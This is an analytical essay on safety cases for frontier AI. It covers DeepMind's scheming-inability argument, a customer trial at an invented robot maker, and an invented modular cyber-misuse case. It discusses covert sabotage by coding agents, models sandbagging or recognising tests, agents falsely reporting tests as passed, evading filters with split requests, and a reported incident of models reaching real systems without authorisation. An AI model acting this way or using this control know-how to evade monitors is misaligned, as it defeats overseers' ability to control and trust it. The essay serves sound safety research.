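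RobotCorp makes robots that share a workspace with people, for example in car factories. Its chief executive wants to speed up software development with a coding agent that runs on Gemini 2.5. The company already has a safety case for code that humans write, so its safety team only has to deal with the new risks. Four people played the experts who write the safety case and the manager who makes the decision, in a trial meant mainly to test a method for showing whether decision-makers understand a safety case well enough to act on it.

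The trial focused on scheming, in which an AI system intentionally and covertly pursues an objective that conflicts with what its developer or user intends. A coding agent would be scheming if it deliberately put a fault in a robot's software and hid it, but not if it introduced the same fault by mistake.

### Google DeepMind's argument

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out the case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). Its top claim was that a model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The argument had two premises:

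1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. The model lacked at least one of these.

Stealth here means the ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness means the ability to discover and use relevant facts about the model's own deployment. The first premise is that severe harm (*H*) requires both sufficient stealth (*S*) and sufficient awareness (*A*), or *H* → (*S* ∧ *A*). It follows that (¬*S* ∨ ¬*A*) → ¬*H*, so a model without sufficient ability in either area cannot cause severe harm. The inference is valid, but if the first premise is wrong, a low score on either ability does very little to show that the model is safe.

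The evidence for the second premise came from tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 2 of 5 stealth challenges and 2 of 11 situational awareness challenges, according to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). These results are weak evidence about later models.

Before the trial, a team of six outside reviewers examined the case, each working about a day a week for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) praise the case for being unusually open about its structure and possible weaknesses. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

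The reviewers also disputed the first premise, which rested on the idea that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more, without anyone needing to hide anything. The reviewers' other main example, the trading firm Knight Capital's loss of over $460 million after a faulty software release in 2012, is weaker because the loss was less than half the $1 billion they used as the threshold for severe harm. Both events show that ordinary controls can let a very costly change through, but because they were accidents, they don't show how easily a deliberate saboteur would succeed.

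### Why the two contracts did not fit

DeepMind did not write its case for customers, and the reviewers could not tell whether the company had used it to decide on deployment or meant it as research. The table compares what the case offered with what RobotCorp needed.

| | DeepMind's case | RobotCorp's need |
|---|---|---|
| Place of use | Inside the developer's own company | RobotCorp |
| Oversight | At least as effective as the developer's oversight of its human staff | Whatever RobotCorp sets up itself |
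| Harm ruled out | "Severe harm", which the reviewers read as losses over $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties | Losses over $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty |
| Confidence | "Almost certainly", with no figure | Probability of harm below 1 in 10,000 |
| Period | Immediate successors of the model, within four months | Three months of use, counting harm over the lifetime of the robots |
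| Defeaters | Several unresolved | Each one answered, or its risk assessed and accepted |

In assume-guarantee terms, RobotCorp couldn't meet the assumptions, and the guarantee was too weak for its needs. Even if it had copied DeepMind's oversight exactly, the claim would still have allowed a loss of $500 million, 50 times RobotCorp's limit. If DeepMind had instead lowered its threshold to $10 million, RobotCorp would still have lacked the oversight the claim depended on.

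RobotCorp would also have struggled to copy that oversight, and could not have discharged an assumption this vague. According to the external reviewers, the case did not specify who reviewed the model's work, how quickly they could intervene, or what authority they had. It also did not specify whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees.

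The $1 billion figure needs some caution because it comes from the reviewers. DeepMind's case did not define severe harm. Another DeepMind paper described it as harm large enough to affect humanity significantly, and left the exact threshold to society. The gap between the two limits could therefore be larger or smaller than a factor of 100. But a robot killing one factory worker would be unacceptable to RobotCorp and well below any plausible reading of DeepMind's threshold.

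The remaining obstacle was the defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step of an argument. Phuong and colleagues had listed many in their own case. AI agents may work faster than human staff and produce more than reviewers can check, the tests may not resemble real work, and the human scores used for comparison came from very few people. The paper maintained that the case would hold for the near future, but it did not estimate how much risk remained from each defeater.

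A customer can address only some of these objections. DeepMind published its tests, so RobotCorp could in principle repeat them on its own agent, with its own tools. That would answer the objection that the original tests mostly examined the model by itself, but it would not settle whether the tests measure the right abilities, a question every other customer would also face.

### An inability argument that relied on control

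DeepMind called this an inability argument, but Barrett and colleagues argue that it was a control argument. The first premise used the stealth of the most skilled humans as its threshold because DeepMind assumed that its oversight would stop any less stealthy model. With weaker oversight, a less stealthy model could cause the same harm. As the paper on the trial puts it, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment", so the customer will need oversight of its own.

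A genuine inability case would make no assumptions about oversight, so any customer could use it. But nobody is likely to produce one for a coding agent with a limit of $10 million, since an agent good enough to write a robot's control software is probably good enough to write a dangerous fault into it. Different customers could also use the same alignment case, because it would argue that the model won't try to cause harm in any setting. Barrett and colleagues knew of no such case, which leaves each customer to build its own control argument.

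DeepMind has since changed its approach to these abilities. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published that April, sets a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. The company then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including from high-risk internal uses, and may consider the model's inclinations and the defences around it as well as its abilities. The framework requires a full safety case only at higher capability levels. This is a more realistic basis for DeepMind's own decisions, but it doesn't solve RobotCorp's problem. The framework's disclosure section covers informing governments and other outside organisations about risks, and doesn't mention conditions of use for customers.

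### What RobotCorp did instead

RobotCorp first planned to let the whole company use the model. Once the team found it couldn't answer the main defeaters in DeepMind's case, it stopped developing that version and narrowed the use. Only the product development team would have the agent. The safety and cybersecurity teams would not use it, because an agent that helped build the company's safeguards could weaken the checks on its own work.

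The new top claim was that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over three months was below 1 in 10,000. The team divided this allowance by cause:

| Cause of harm | Allowance | Where the argument goes |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | A separate safety case, not written |
| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | A separate safety case, not written |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | This safety case |

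These add up to 1 in 10,000, provided that every possible accident belongs to exactly one row. The team assigned accidents with several causes to the dominant one, but had not tested that rule or derived the 1 in 10,000 from anything. The draft also allocates the whole 1 in 40,000 for scheming to harm through the robots' code, which leaves nothing for harm through RobotCorp's other systems, such as finance. The team noted that it had not yet decided how to divide this figure.

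For harm through the code, the safety case had three parts. One was DeepMind's inability argument, which the team kept only as additional support and expected to delete from the next version. Another was a set of physical limits on the robot that no software can override, along with safety monitoring that doesn't depend on the agent's code. The third was oversight of the code itself:

- Every change must correspond to an approved requirement or request.
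- Several automated tools check the code in an environment that the agent can't alter.
- The company analyses the agent's changes together as well as one at a time.
- Two people review each change that affects safety, and the engineer who gave the agent the task can't be a reviewer.
- If staff confirm scheming, they suspend the agent and withdraw its recent work from every version under development until someone has checked it again.

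This replaced DeepMind's assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on people. RobotCorp's version requires the checks to catch a stated proportion of harmful changes, whether or not the reviewers are cleverer than the agent. Engineers can measure the proportion caught by planting test faults, though the team had not yet chosen the proportion to require. The team also required that the checks not share a weakness, so it would not count a tool as independent if the agent had helped to write it. Non-interference on a shared aircraft computer raises the same concern, but here one of the "applications", the agent, might be working on the platform.

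The claim covered one configuration, which the team defined as the model version, the software around the model and the agent's permissions. If any of these changed, such as in a move from Gemini 2.5 to a hypothetical 2.6, the agent could still propose code but could not merge it into the product until RobotCorp had repeated its validation. DeepMind's four-month period had no such trigger. The reviewers considered this a fundamental weakness because the case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers are actively trying to improve some of them, such as planning and awareness of context, which make a model more useful.

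Suspending the agent would not affect robots already in factories. RobotCorp planned to audit the software those robots had shipped with and recall them if necessary, with the physical limits as the last protection.

Finally, the team changed the decision because it had almost no evidence that the new controls worked and so could not justify deployment. It asked the head of product development to decide whether to fund building the controls and collecting the evidence, and left deployment to a later review. A company can easily reverse a funding decision, so the case for it can be weaker. But Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the cost of the controls with the expected gain in productivity, which is what a manager would most need to know to make that decision.

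The trial is limited evidence about reuse in general because it involved one invented company and one component case, and nobody deployed anything. Stephen Barrett led both the external review and the trial, and Robin Bloomfield worked on both, so the trial does not independently confirm the review's criticisms. DeepMind's staff took no part in the role-play and might have been able to clarify some of the assumptions. But the main mismatch doesn't depend on the details of RobotCorp. Any outside customer would lack Google's internal oversight, and most would have to prevent harms far smaller than $1 billion. The trial could not test whether a case written for customers would save them much work, because no developer had supplied one.

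### What suppliers provide in other industries

Makers of safety-related components have long had this problem. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) explains that the manufacturer knows how the component can fail but not what the customer will connect it to, where it will run or who will maintain it, whereas the customer knows those things but not the details of the component's design. Three standards deal with this division of knowledge in similar ways.

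IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, requires a safety manual for every component that claims to comply. The manual includes the maximum interval between proof tests, which reveal faults that would otherwise stay hidden until an emergency. Suppose a shut-off valve develops such a fault at a rate *λ* of once per million hours, and its owner tests it every *T* hours and repairs any fault found. The average probability that it fails when needed is approximately *λT*/2. For the same valve, that is about 0.004 with yearly tests (8,760 hours) and about 0.022 with a test every five years. The manufacturer's figure for this probability therefore holds only if the customer tests the valve at least as often as the manual specifies.

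ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, allows a supplier to develop a "safety element out of context", a component for which no particular vehicle exists yet. The supplier writes down assumptions of use and designs to them. For example, a chip maker might assume that a separate circuit will monitor the chip's supply voltage. Whoever integrates the chip then has to verify the assumptions against the actual vehicle's safety requirements (Myklebust and Stålhane, 2022, *Purchasers and integrators of safety components and products*).

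EN 50129, the railway signalling standard, makes safety-related application conditions an important part of the safety case. These are the conditions under which the product is safe to use. For example, the supplier of a train detector might require the operator to stop relying on it after a power cut until staff have confirmed that the track is empty.

In a small survey, Myklebust and Stålhane found that safety manuals ran to 100–200 pages. They also warn that a supplier may write a condition to avoid fixing a design fault, and that a certifier may accept a condition that is unacceptable to the customer. An AI developer could easily do the same by requiring that "a competent person checks all output". That condition might cancel most of the benefit for a customer that bought the model to save programmers' time.

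Responsibilities can also remain unclear. For equipment that exchanges safety data, the OPC Foundation's *Safety manual* requirements include a timing check that the vendor, the integrator or both may have to implement, so the two companies have to agree on who will implement it.

### A sample sheet for an AI model

Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply safety application conditions, an analysis of how the model can fail or be attacked, and test results tied to an identified configuration. The sheet below shows how the main entries might look for a hypothetical coding agent, using invented figures.

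| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Model 7.2 with the supplier's coding tools, release 3 |
| Intended use | Proposing changes to software |
| Excluded uses | Approving its own changes; building or altering the tools that check them |
| Claim | The agent deliberately sabotages its task in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions, with 95% confidence |
| Evidence | 3,000 test sessions on typical customer tasks, with no sabotage found; assessors may inspect the set-up and records |
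| Conditions for the customer | Use the supplied tools unmodified; give the agent no internet access and no permission to merge code; keep to the types of task tested |
| Left to the customer | Detecting sabotage and preventing it from causing harm |
| Not covered | Honest mistakes; misuse by people |
| Known failures | In about 1 in 200 sessions, the agent reports tests as passed without running them |
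| Open defeaters | The model may behave differently when it recognises a test; the graders may have missed sabotage |
| Validity | Six months, or until the configuration changes |
| Changes | The supplier gives 30 days' notice before replacing the model |
| Incidents | Customers report suspected sabotage to the supplier, which warns other customers within two days |

The claim doesn't cover financial losses or deaths, because the supplier doesn't know whether the code will run a robot or a website. The customer works out the risk of harm from its own system. The claim also makes no assumption about the customer's reviewers, and the customer can check every condition.

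The figure of 1 in 1,000 comes from the number of tests. If the agent sabotaged 1 session in 1,000, the probability of no sabotage in 3,000 sessions would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher rate would make that probability even lower.

Suppose RobotCorp runs 10,000 sessions in three months and, under the supplier's claim, up to 10 of them are sabotaged on average. To stay within its allowance of 1 in 40,000, RobotCorp has to show that each sabotaged session has at most a 1 in 400,000 chance of leading to unacceptable harm. It could do this if code oversight missed 1 in 100 harmful changes and the robot's physical limits failed to prevent harm from 1 in 4,000 of those missed. Without those controls, the supplier would need about 1.2 billion clean test sessions to support the same conclusion.

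The calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real sessions and that the graders recognise sabotage. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the true rate could be well above 1 in 1,000, and running more tests of the same kind would not reveal this. The sheet should therefore list the open defeaters, because a customer may decide to assume a much higher rate and strengthen its own controls.

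A developer could object that a general-purpose model has too many uses for such a sheet. The 61508 Association says that highly configurable equipment needs a more detailed manual, which has to state what each permitted combination can achieve. The developer could start with a few common uses and leave the others outside the claim. It would still have to repeat the work for new versions, and reviewers would need access to some confidential material. The external reviewers suggest publishing the structure of the argument and giving trusted assessors controlled access to the rest.

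## Designing modules and contracts for a frontier AI safety case

A sheet of conditions covers only what a developer tells its customers. A developer could also use modules and contracts inside its own safety case, where different teams may look after the model, the safeguards and the servers. Published proposals only partly develop this idea.

Lee and colleagues write that a full AI safety case "can be built as a network of reusable modules", in which developers replace only the specific claims and evidence for each new system. The modules follow four patterns, or outline arguments for recurring problems. The first deals with abilities and risks that only testing reveals, the second with showing that a system is no riskier than what it replaces, the third with continual updates, and the fourth with numerical safety limits. A chatbot's developer might use the first pattern for its tests,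 the second to compare the chatbot with a human help desk, and the third for new versions. The developer could then update each module independently.

Their paragraph on this doesn't explain how to state what each module needs from the others, or how to check that two modules fit. Their case study, an AI system that replaces one of two reviewers of government tenders, uses only the comparison pattern, so it doesn't test a combination. In a shorter example, they conclude that a document evaluation system is safe because its policy, testing, control and monitoring layers each meet their own criteria and someone has verified the interfaces between them. The example doesn't describe how to verify those interfaces, which is most of the difficulty.

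Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has some of the structure of a modular case. Its misalignment section makes eight claims, and the subclaims of Claim 5 separate reversible from irreversible threats and internal from external use. Mowshowitz notes in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic accepts that many other claims would fail if Claim 1, about covert capabilities, proved false. But the report's outline contains claims, subclaims and limitations, with no interfaces or contracts between them.

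The claim numbers also change between reports. In Anthropic's February report, Claim 1 was about what to expect from earlier models and from training. A customer whose safety case cited Claim 1 would have found a different claim under that number six months later.

More generally, Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety" that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Contracts need such claims, because nobody can match two goals that are only implied.

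### An invented case with five modules

Suppose a developer vets 200 companies and sells them access to a model called Heron 2, which they use to find and fix software weaknesses. The developer, the model and all their figures are invented. The safety case is about cyber misuse, such as someone using Heron 2 to break into a hospital's network.

Every claim in the case applies to one configuration:

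| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Weights | Heron 2, build 14, identified by a checksum (a number that changes if anyone alters the file) |
| Tools | A code sandbox without internet access |
| Filter | Version 6, which blocks any request with a risk score above 0.3 |
| Customers | 200 vetted companies, with no fine-tuning |

The top-level module has no evidence of its own and relies on the other four:

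| Top-level module | Entry |
|---|---|
| Offers T1 | In any 90 days, the chance that someone uses Heron 2 to cause serious cyber harm is below 1 in 1,000. |
| Needs | Claims about capability, safeguards, access and monitoring |
| Context | The configuration above; "serious" means a death or a loss of more than $10 million |

The capability module covers what Heron 2 could do for an attacker if nothing blocked the requests:

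| Capability module | Entry |
|---|---|
| Offers C1 | Without the filter, Heron 2 breaks into a defended network in fewer than 5% of 10-hour attempts. |
| Needs | Customers can't change the weights or add tools. The model did its best in the tests. |
| Evidence | 60 attempts by expert testers, with no success |

If the true success rate were 5%, the chance of 60 failures in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the tests support C1 with roughly 95% confidence. For the most capable real models, testing alone cannot always support even this kind of claim. In June, METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. To do so by testing alone, METR would have needed more hard tasks. A capability module for such a model could report scores, but its author would need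 other evidence to support an upper limit.

The safeguards module covers the filter:

| Safeguards module | Entry |
|---|---|
| Offers S1 | The filter blocks at least 99% of disallowed cyber requests. |
| Needs | Every request passes through the filter. Real traffic resembles the tests. |
| Evidence | 10,000 disallowed test requests, of which 80 got through |

The access module covers the accounts, the servers and the security of the weights. All requests are supposed to arrive through a gateway, a program that checks each account and passes its requests on.

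| Access module | Entry |
|---|---|
| Offers A1 | The servers that run Heron 2 accept requests only from the gateway. |
| Offers A2 | The gateway sends every request to the filter and records it in a log. |
| Offers A3 | Customers can't copy or change the weights, or add tools. |
| Offers A4 | The gateway suspends an account after five blocked requests, and limits each account to 30 hours of model time a week. |
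| Offers A5 | At most 1 in 2,000 accounts falls into malicious hands in 90 days. |
| Needs | The cloud provider keeps its customers' machines separate. |
| Evidence | Attempts by hired experts to get round the gateway; a weekly comparison of the processor time billed with the requests logged; identity checks |

Comparing the bills with the log matters because searching the log can't reveal requests that were never recorded in it. If the provider bills for far more processor time than the logged requests would use, someone may be running the model in a way that bypasses the log.

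The monitoring module covers what happens when the filter fails:

| Monitoring module | Entry |
|---|---|
| Offers M1 | Staff find and close any gap in the filter within 7 days of its first use. |
| Needs | The log contains every request. A request that fools the filter doesn't also fool the monitor. |
| Evidence | 400 disallowed requests that staff planted in the log, all found within 5 days |

Seven days would be hard to achieve. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse that went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an incident in January 2026 in which a model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system. The company found the incident in August. Its first search covered about 141,000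 transcripts but missed the set that contained the incident, and a later search covered 481 million. The incident happened during an evaluation, so it doesn't directly measure how well the company monitors customers. But it suggests that an author should support M1 with records of how long real gaps lasted, as well as with planted requests.

The top-level module combines the claims by following an attacker through the system:

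1. With 200 accounts and a 1 in 2,000 chance for each, the expected number of malicious accounts in 90 days is 0.1.
2. A malicious account can have five requests blocked before the gateway suspends it. The chance that at least one gets through first is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%.
3. Suppose the attacker can then keep using the same gap. Monitoring closes it within 7 days, which leaves 30 hours of model time, enough for three attempts. At 5% each, the chance of success is at most 15%.
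4. The total is 0.1 × 0.049 × 0.15, or about 1 in 1,400.

This is within the 1 in 1,000 that T1 allows, if the failures are independent enough for their probabilities to be multiplied. A5 is probably the least certain figure. To establish it from experience alone, the developer would need about 6,000 accounts to complete 90 days without malicious use. With 200 customers, that would take seven and a half years, so A5 rests mostly on judgement. The result also depends heavily on monitoring. If a gap stayed open for all 90 days, the attacker would have time for 38 attempts, C1 would no longer give a useful limit, and the total would rise to about 1 in 200.

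### Discharging the assumptions

The modules make seven assumptions, and the developer has to find support for each of them:

| Assumption | Made by | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request passes through the filter | Safeguards | A1 and A2 in Access | Discharged |
| The log contains every request | Monitoring | A1 and A2 in Access | Discharged |
| Customers can't change the weights or add tools | Capability | A3 in Access | Discharged |
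| The cloud provider keeps its customers' machines separate | Access | The provider's independent audit | Discharged until the audit expires |
| A request that fools the filter doesn't also fool the monitor | Monitoring | Separate training data for the two | Partly open |
| The model did its best in the tests | Capability | None | Open |
| Real traffic resembles the tests | Safeguards | None | Open |

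The first three are straightforward because they concern routes and permissions, which engineers can inspect. The fourth relies on a fact about the environment, so somebody has to record when the audit expires.

The fifth is harder because the filter and the monitor may both miss the same requests if the developer trained them on the same examples. Separate training data makes this less likely, but two teams could still overlook the same trick. The planted requests help only with tricks that the staff already know.

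No module can show that real traffic resembles the tests. The safeguards team can compare its test requests with the real ones that the filter blocked, but it can't sample the harmful requests that got past the filter unnoticed, which matter most. Attackers also change their methods once they learn what the filter blocks.

The developer can state this assumption openly and calculate how wrong it could be before T1 fails. With the other figures unchanged, T1 holds as long as the filter blocks at least 98.6% of real disallowed requests. The filter blocked 99.2% in tests, which leaves a margin of only 0.6 percentage points. If the safeguards team can't argue that real performance falls within that margin, the developer should treat T1 as conditional. It could then strengthen another safeguard, for example by suspending accounts after two blocked requests instead of five. That would let the filter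 miss up to 3.4% of real disallowed requests before T1 failed, but the gateway would suspend more innocent customers.

### The contract between safeguards and access

The safeguards team needs "every request passes through the filter", but the access module doesn't contain that exact claim. The contract has to supply the reasoning that connects them:

| Part of the contract | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal needing support | Every request to Heron 2 passes through the filter (Safeguards). |
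| Context of that goal | "Request" includes text that the model reads from files and tools. |
| Strategy | Argue that there is only one route to the model and that the filter is on it. |
| Justification | If the servers accept requests only from the gateway, and the gateway sends all of them to the filter, none can reach the model unfiltered. |
| Supporting goals | A1 and A2 (Access) |
| Context of those goals | All servers that run build 14, including those for staff and contractors; files and tool output also pass through the gateway |
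| Review when | Anyone adds a server, a tool or a type of account |

Neither A1 nor A2 is enough alone, because a request could avoid the filter either by bypassing the gateway or by passing through it unfiltered.

Suppose the first draft of the access module had covered only the servers that customers used, while contractors who rated the model's answers used separate ones. The goal titles would still have matched, so the contract's author would have found the problem only by asking which servers A1 covered.

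Something similar happened to Anthropic in 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes two failures on the same contractor platforms. The first was the unfiltered chats in the headline. In the second, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological requests. Anthropic closed the route the day an outside tip alerted it to the problem, and nobody took the model weights. A contract like the one above would have required someone to state whether contractors were included. It couldn't have prevented the theft of a key, but with A1 in force the key would have given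 access only to filtered answers.

### Three changes to Heron 2

The developer now considers three changes and classifies them by Kelly's method:

| Module | Retrained filter | New tool: vulnerability database | Fine-tuning for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top level | Update the version number | Update the list of tools | Revise |
| Capability | Unaffected | Test again | Revise |
| Safeguards | Revise | Re-examine | Revise |
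| Access | Unaffected | Unaffected if the tool is read-only and behind the gateway | Revise |
| Monitoring | Unaffected if its training data is still separate | Unaffected if the log includes the tool's output | Revise |
| Class | Local | Non-local | Architectural |

**The retrained filter.** Version 7 misses 60 of the 10,000 test requests, compared with 80 for version 6. It still supports S1 under the same assumptions, so the change is local. But an average can hide a loss. Suppose 9,000 of the test requests are single messages and 1,000 split a harmful task into several innocent-looking ones:

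| Filter | Single messages missed | Split requests missed | Blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 6 | 60 of 9,000 | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 99.2% |
| Version 7 | 10 of 9,000 | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 99.4% |

If attackers sent only split requests, the total risk would be about 1 in 700 with version 6 and about 1 in 300 with version 7. Neither would satisfy T1, and version 7 would be much worse despite its better average. The open assumption about real traffic therefore affects even the simplest change. The safeguards team could reduce the problem by offering a separate claim for each type of request.

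The team might also retrain the filter on requests that the monitor caught. This would probably improve the filter, but the two would then share training data, and the change would no longer be local.

Heron 2 gets a new tool that gives it read-only access to a database of known software vulnerabilities. The capability team has to repeat its 60 attempts, because a model that can look up a recent flaw may succeed where it failed before. The safeguards team has to check that the filter works on text from the database. The access and monitoring modules can stay the same if they already cover tool output as part of a request. A tool that let Heron 2 run commands on the open internet would affect all five modules.

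**Fine-tuning.** Customers want to train Heron 2 further on their own data. This would contradict A3 and remove the fixed set of weights that every claim refers to. A fine-tuned copy may be better at attacks than the model the capability team tested. A customer might also train its copy to understand a private code that neither the filter nor the monitor can read.

If each of the 200 customers had one copy, testing every copy separately with 60 attempts of 10 hours would take 120,000 hours of model time, and the developer would have to repeat the tests whenever a customer retrained its copy. The developer could instead try Kelly's idea of a blueprint, with one argument for a whole class of permitted configurations. For example, the developer might allow only small datasets that its staff had inspected. But the argument would need a rule that predicts which datasets leave the model's dangerous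 abilities unchanged, and probably no one could justify such a rule today.

### Where the comparison with avionics breaks down

Some parts of the Heron 2 case are very similar to an IMA platform. The gateway keeps accounts apart much as a kernel keeps applications apart, and the sandbox limits what a program can reach. Engineers can inspect these boundaries and attack them in tests.

The boundaries work only if they are configured correctly. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, and they gained access to real systems. All four evaluations came from the same partner. A comparable error in avionics would be a wrong entry in a partitioning table. An AI developer could guard against it by testing each sandbox for outside connections before starting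 the model.

The weights have no such boundaries. A memory management unit enforces a list of permitted addresses, but nobody can write a similar list that separates Heron 2's skill at repairing software from its skill at attacking it. The same weights produce both skills, along with the model's honesty and its willingness to follow instructions, so a developer that retrained the model to write better repairs might change any of the others.

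Lee and colleagues say the abilities of such models emerge from their data and training scale, and that developers discover these abilities afterwards. Anthropic's August report lists sudden changes with scale among its limitations. Modules therefore save much less work when the weights change than when something around the weights changes. A developer can keep its capability tests after replacing a filter, but has to establish every claim about the model's behaviour again after replacing the weights.

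Safeguards that look separate can also fail together if they share weights. If the developer built both the filter and the monitor from Heron 2, a wording that fooled one would probably fool the other. The architecture view would still show two boxes, much as Ariane 5 had two inertial units running the same software.

The guarantees also differ in reliability. A timer that ends fuel gauging's turn after 10 milliseconds works every time unless the hardware fails. The filter blocks 99% of a sample, and attackers look for what it misses. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts without being suspended would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. S1 therefore provides little assurance without A4, even though neither module's author needs to understand how the other module works.

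A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. C1 relies on 60 failures, which are weak evidence if Heron 2 failed on purpose.

Real developers take this possibility seriously but disagree with their critics about how much it matters. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic argues that this only partially undermines its alignment assessment. He thinks it could undermine the assessment considerably, and more so if the model is dangerous. In March, METR (2026) had raised the same issue as its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

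Test recognition can affect several modules at once, which is its worst feature for a modular case. Heron 2's capability tests, and any tests of its honesty or its refusal of harmful requests, could all give wrong results for the same reason. Each module's author might have recorded a small doubt about this. If the top-level module treated those doubts as independent, it would greatly overstate how much confidence the case justifies.

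### The objection that modules hide the whole

Feakins and colleagues would probably object to this design. Their complaint about a separate "pretraining safety case" is part of a broader complaint that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on whether a finished model passes its tests. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout development. Tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only one step in the argument that an engine is safe.

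The objection applies to Heron 2, because none of its five modules covers training. Suppose the training team had rewarded Heron 2 for finishing tasks without setting off the monitor. The model might have learned to word its work in ways the monitor misses. Alerts would fall and monitoring would seem to have improved, but the five interfaces would not reveal the cause.

The best reply is to add what is missing. A sixth module could cover training, and the other modules could use its claims as context. The monitoring team would then have to write down its assumption that "training gave no reward for avoiding the monitor", and the training team would have to support that claim or admit that it couldn't. The top-level module also needs an owner who looks for causes that affect several modules. Feakins and colleagues say that conventional safety cases can include analysis of components as well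 as the whole system, so they don't reject division itself.

A single undivided document doesn't guarantee a view of the whole either. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of his objections in its report and then reaches its conclusions as if it hadn't. A contract would at least record which conclusions have to change when someone concedes a point. This reply is convincing for dependencies that people have thought of, but Feakins and colleagues are right to worry about dependencies inside the weights, which nobody can list.

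Reviews of Anthropic's reports provide some evidence of what happens when outsiders examine one part at a time. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment of that section. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

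Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

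In modular terms, one module supported most of the conclusion. A reader who saw only that the overall claim held could easily have assumed that the alignment and monitoring arguments were also sound. The review found otherwise while examining a single section, which is a reason to review a case in parts. But the reviewers needed the confidential evidence to do it, so a public interface alone would have misled them about monitoring.

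METR's reviews of another section, on the risk that AI systems automate research, fit the same pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found the section's evidence inadequate. The section relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, that the model couldn't do the research. METR had much more access for its November report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again judged catastrophic risk to be low, this time for the models of July 2026, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

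Reviewers who assessed the two sections separately could count limited capability as support for each and miss that both conclusions would weaken together. A developer can check for this by changing one module's claim and recalculating the total risk. If the next version of Heron 2 succeeded in half of its attempts instead of fewer than 5%, the chance of success in three attempts would rise from at most 15% to 87.5%. The total risk would then be about 1 in 230, more than four times what T1 allows, even if the filter, the gateway and the monitor worked as before.
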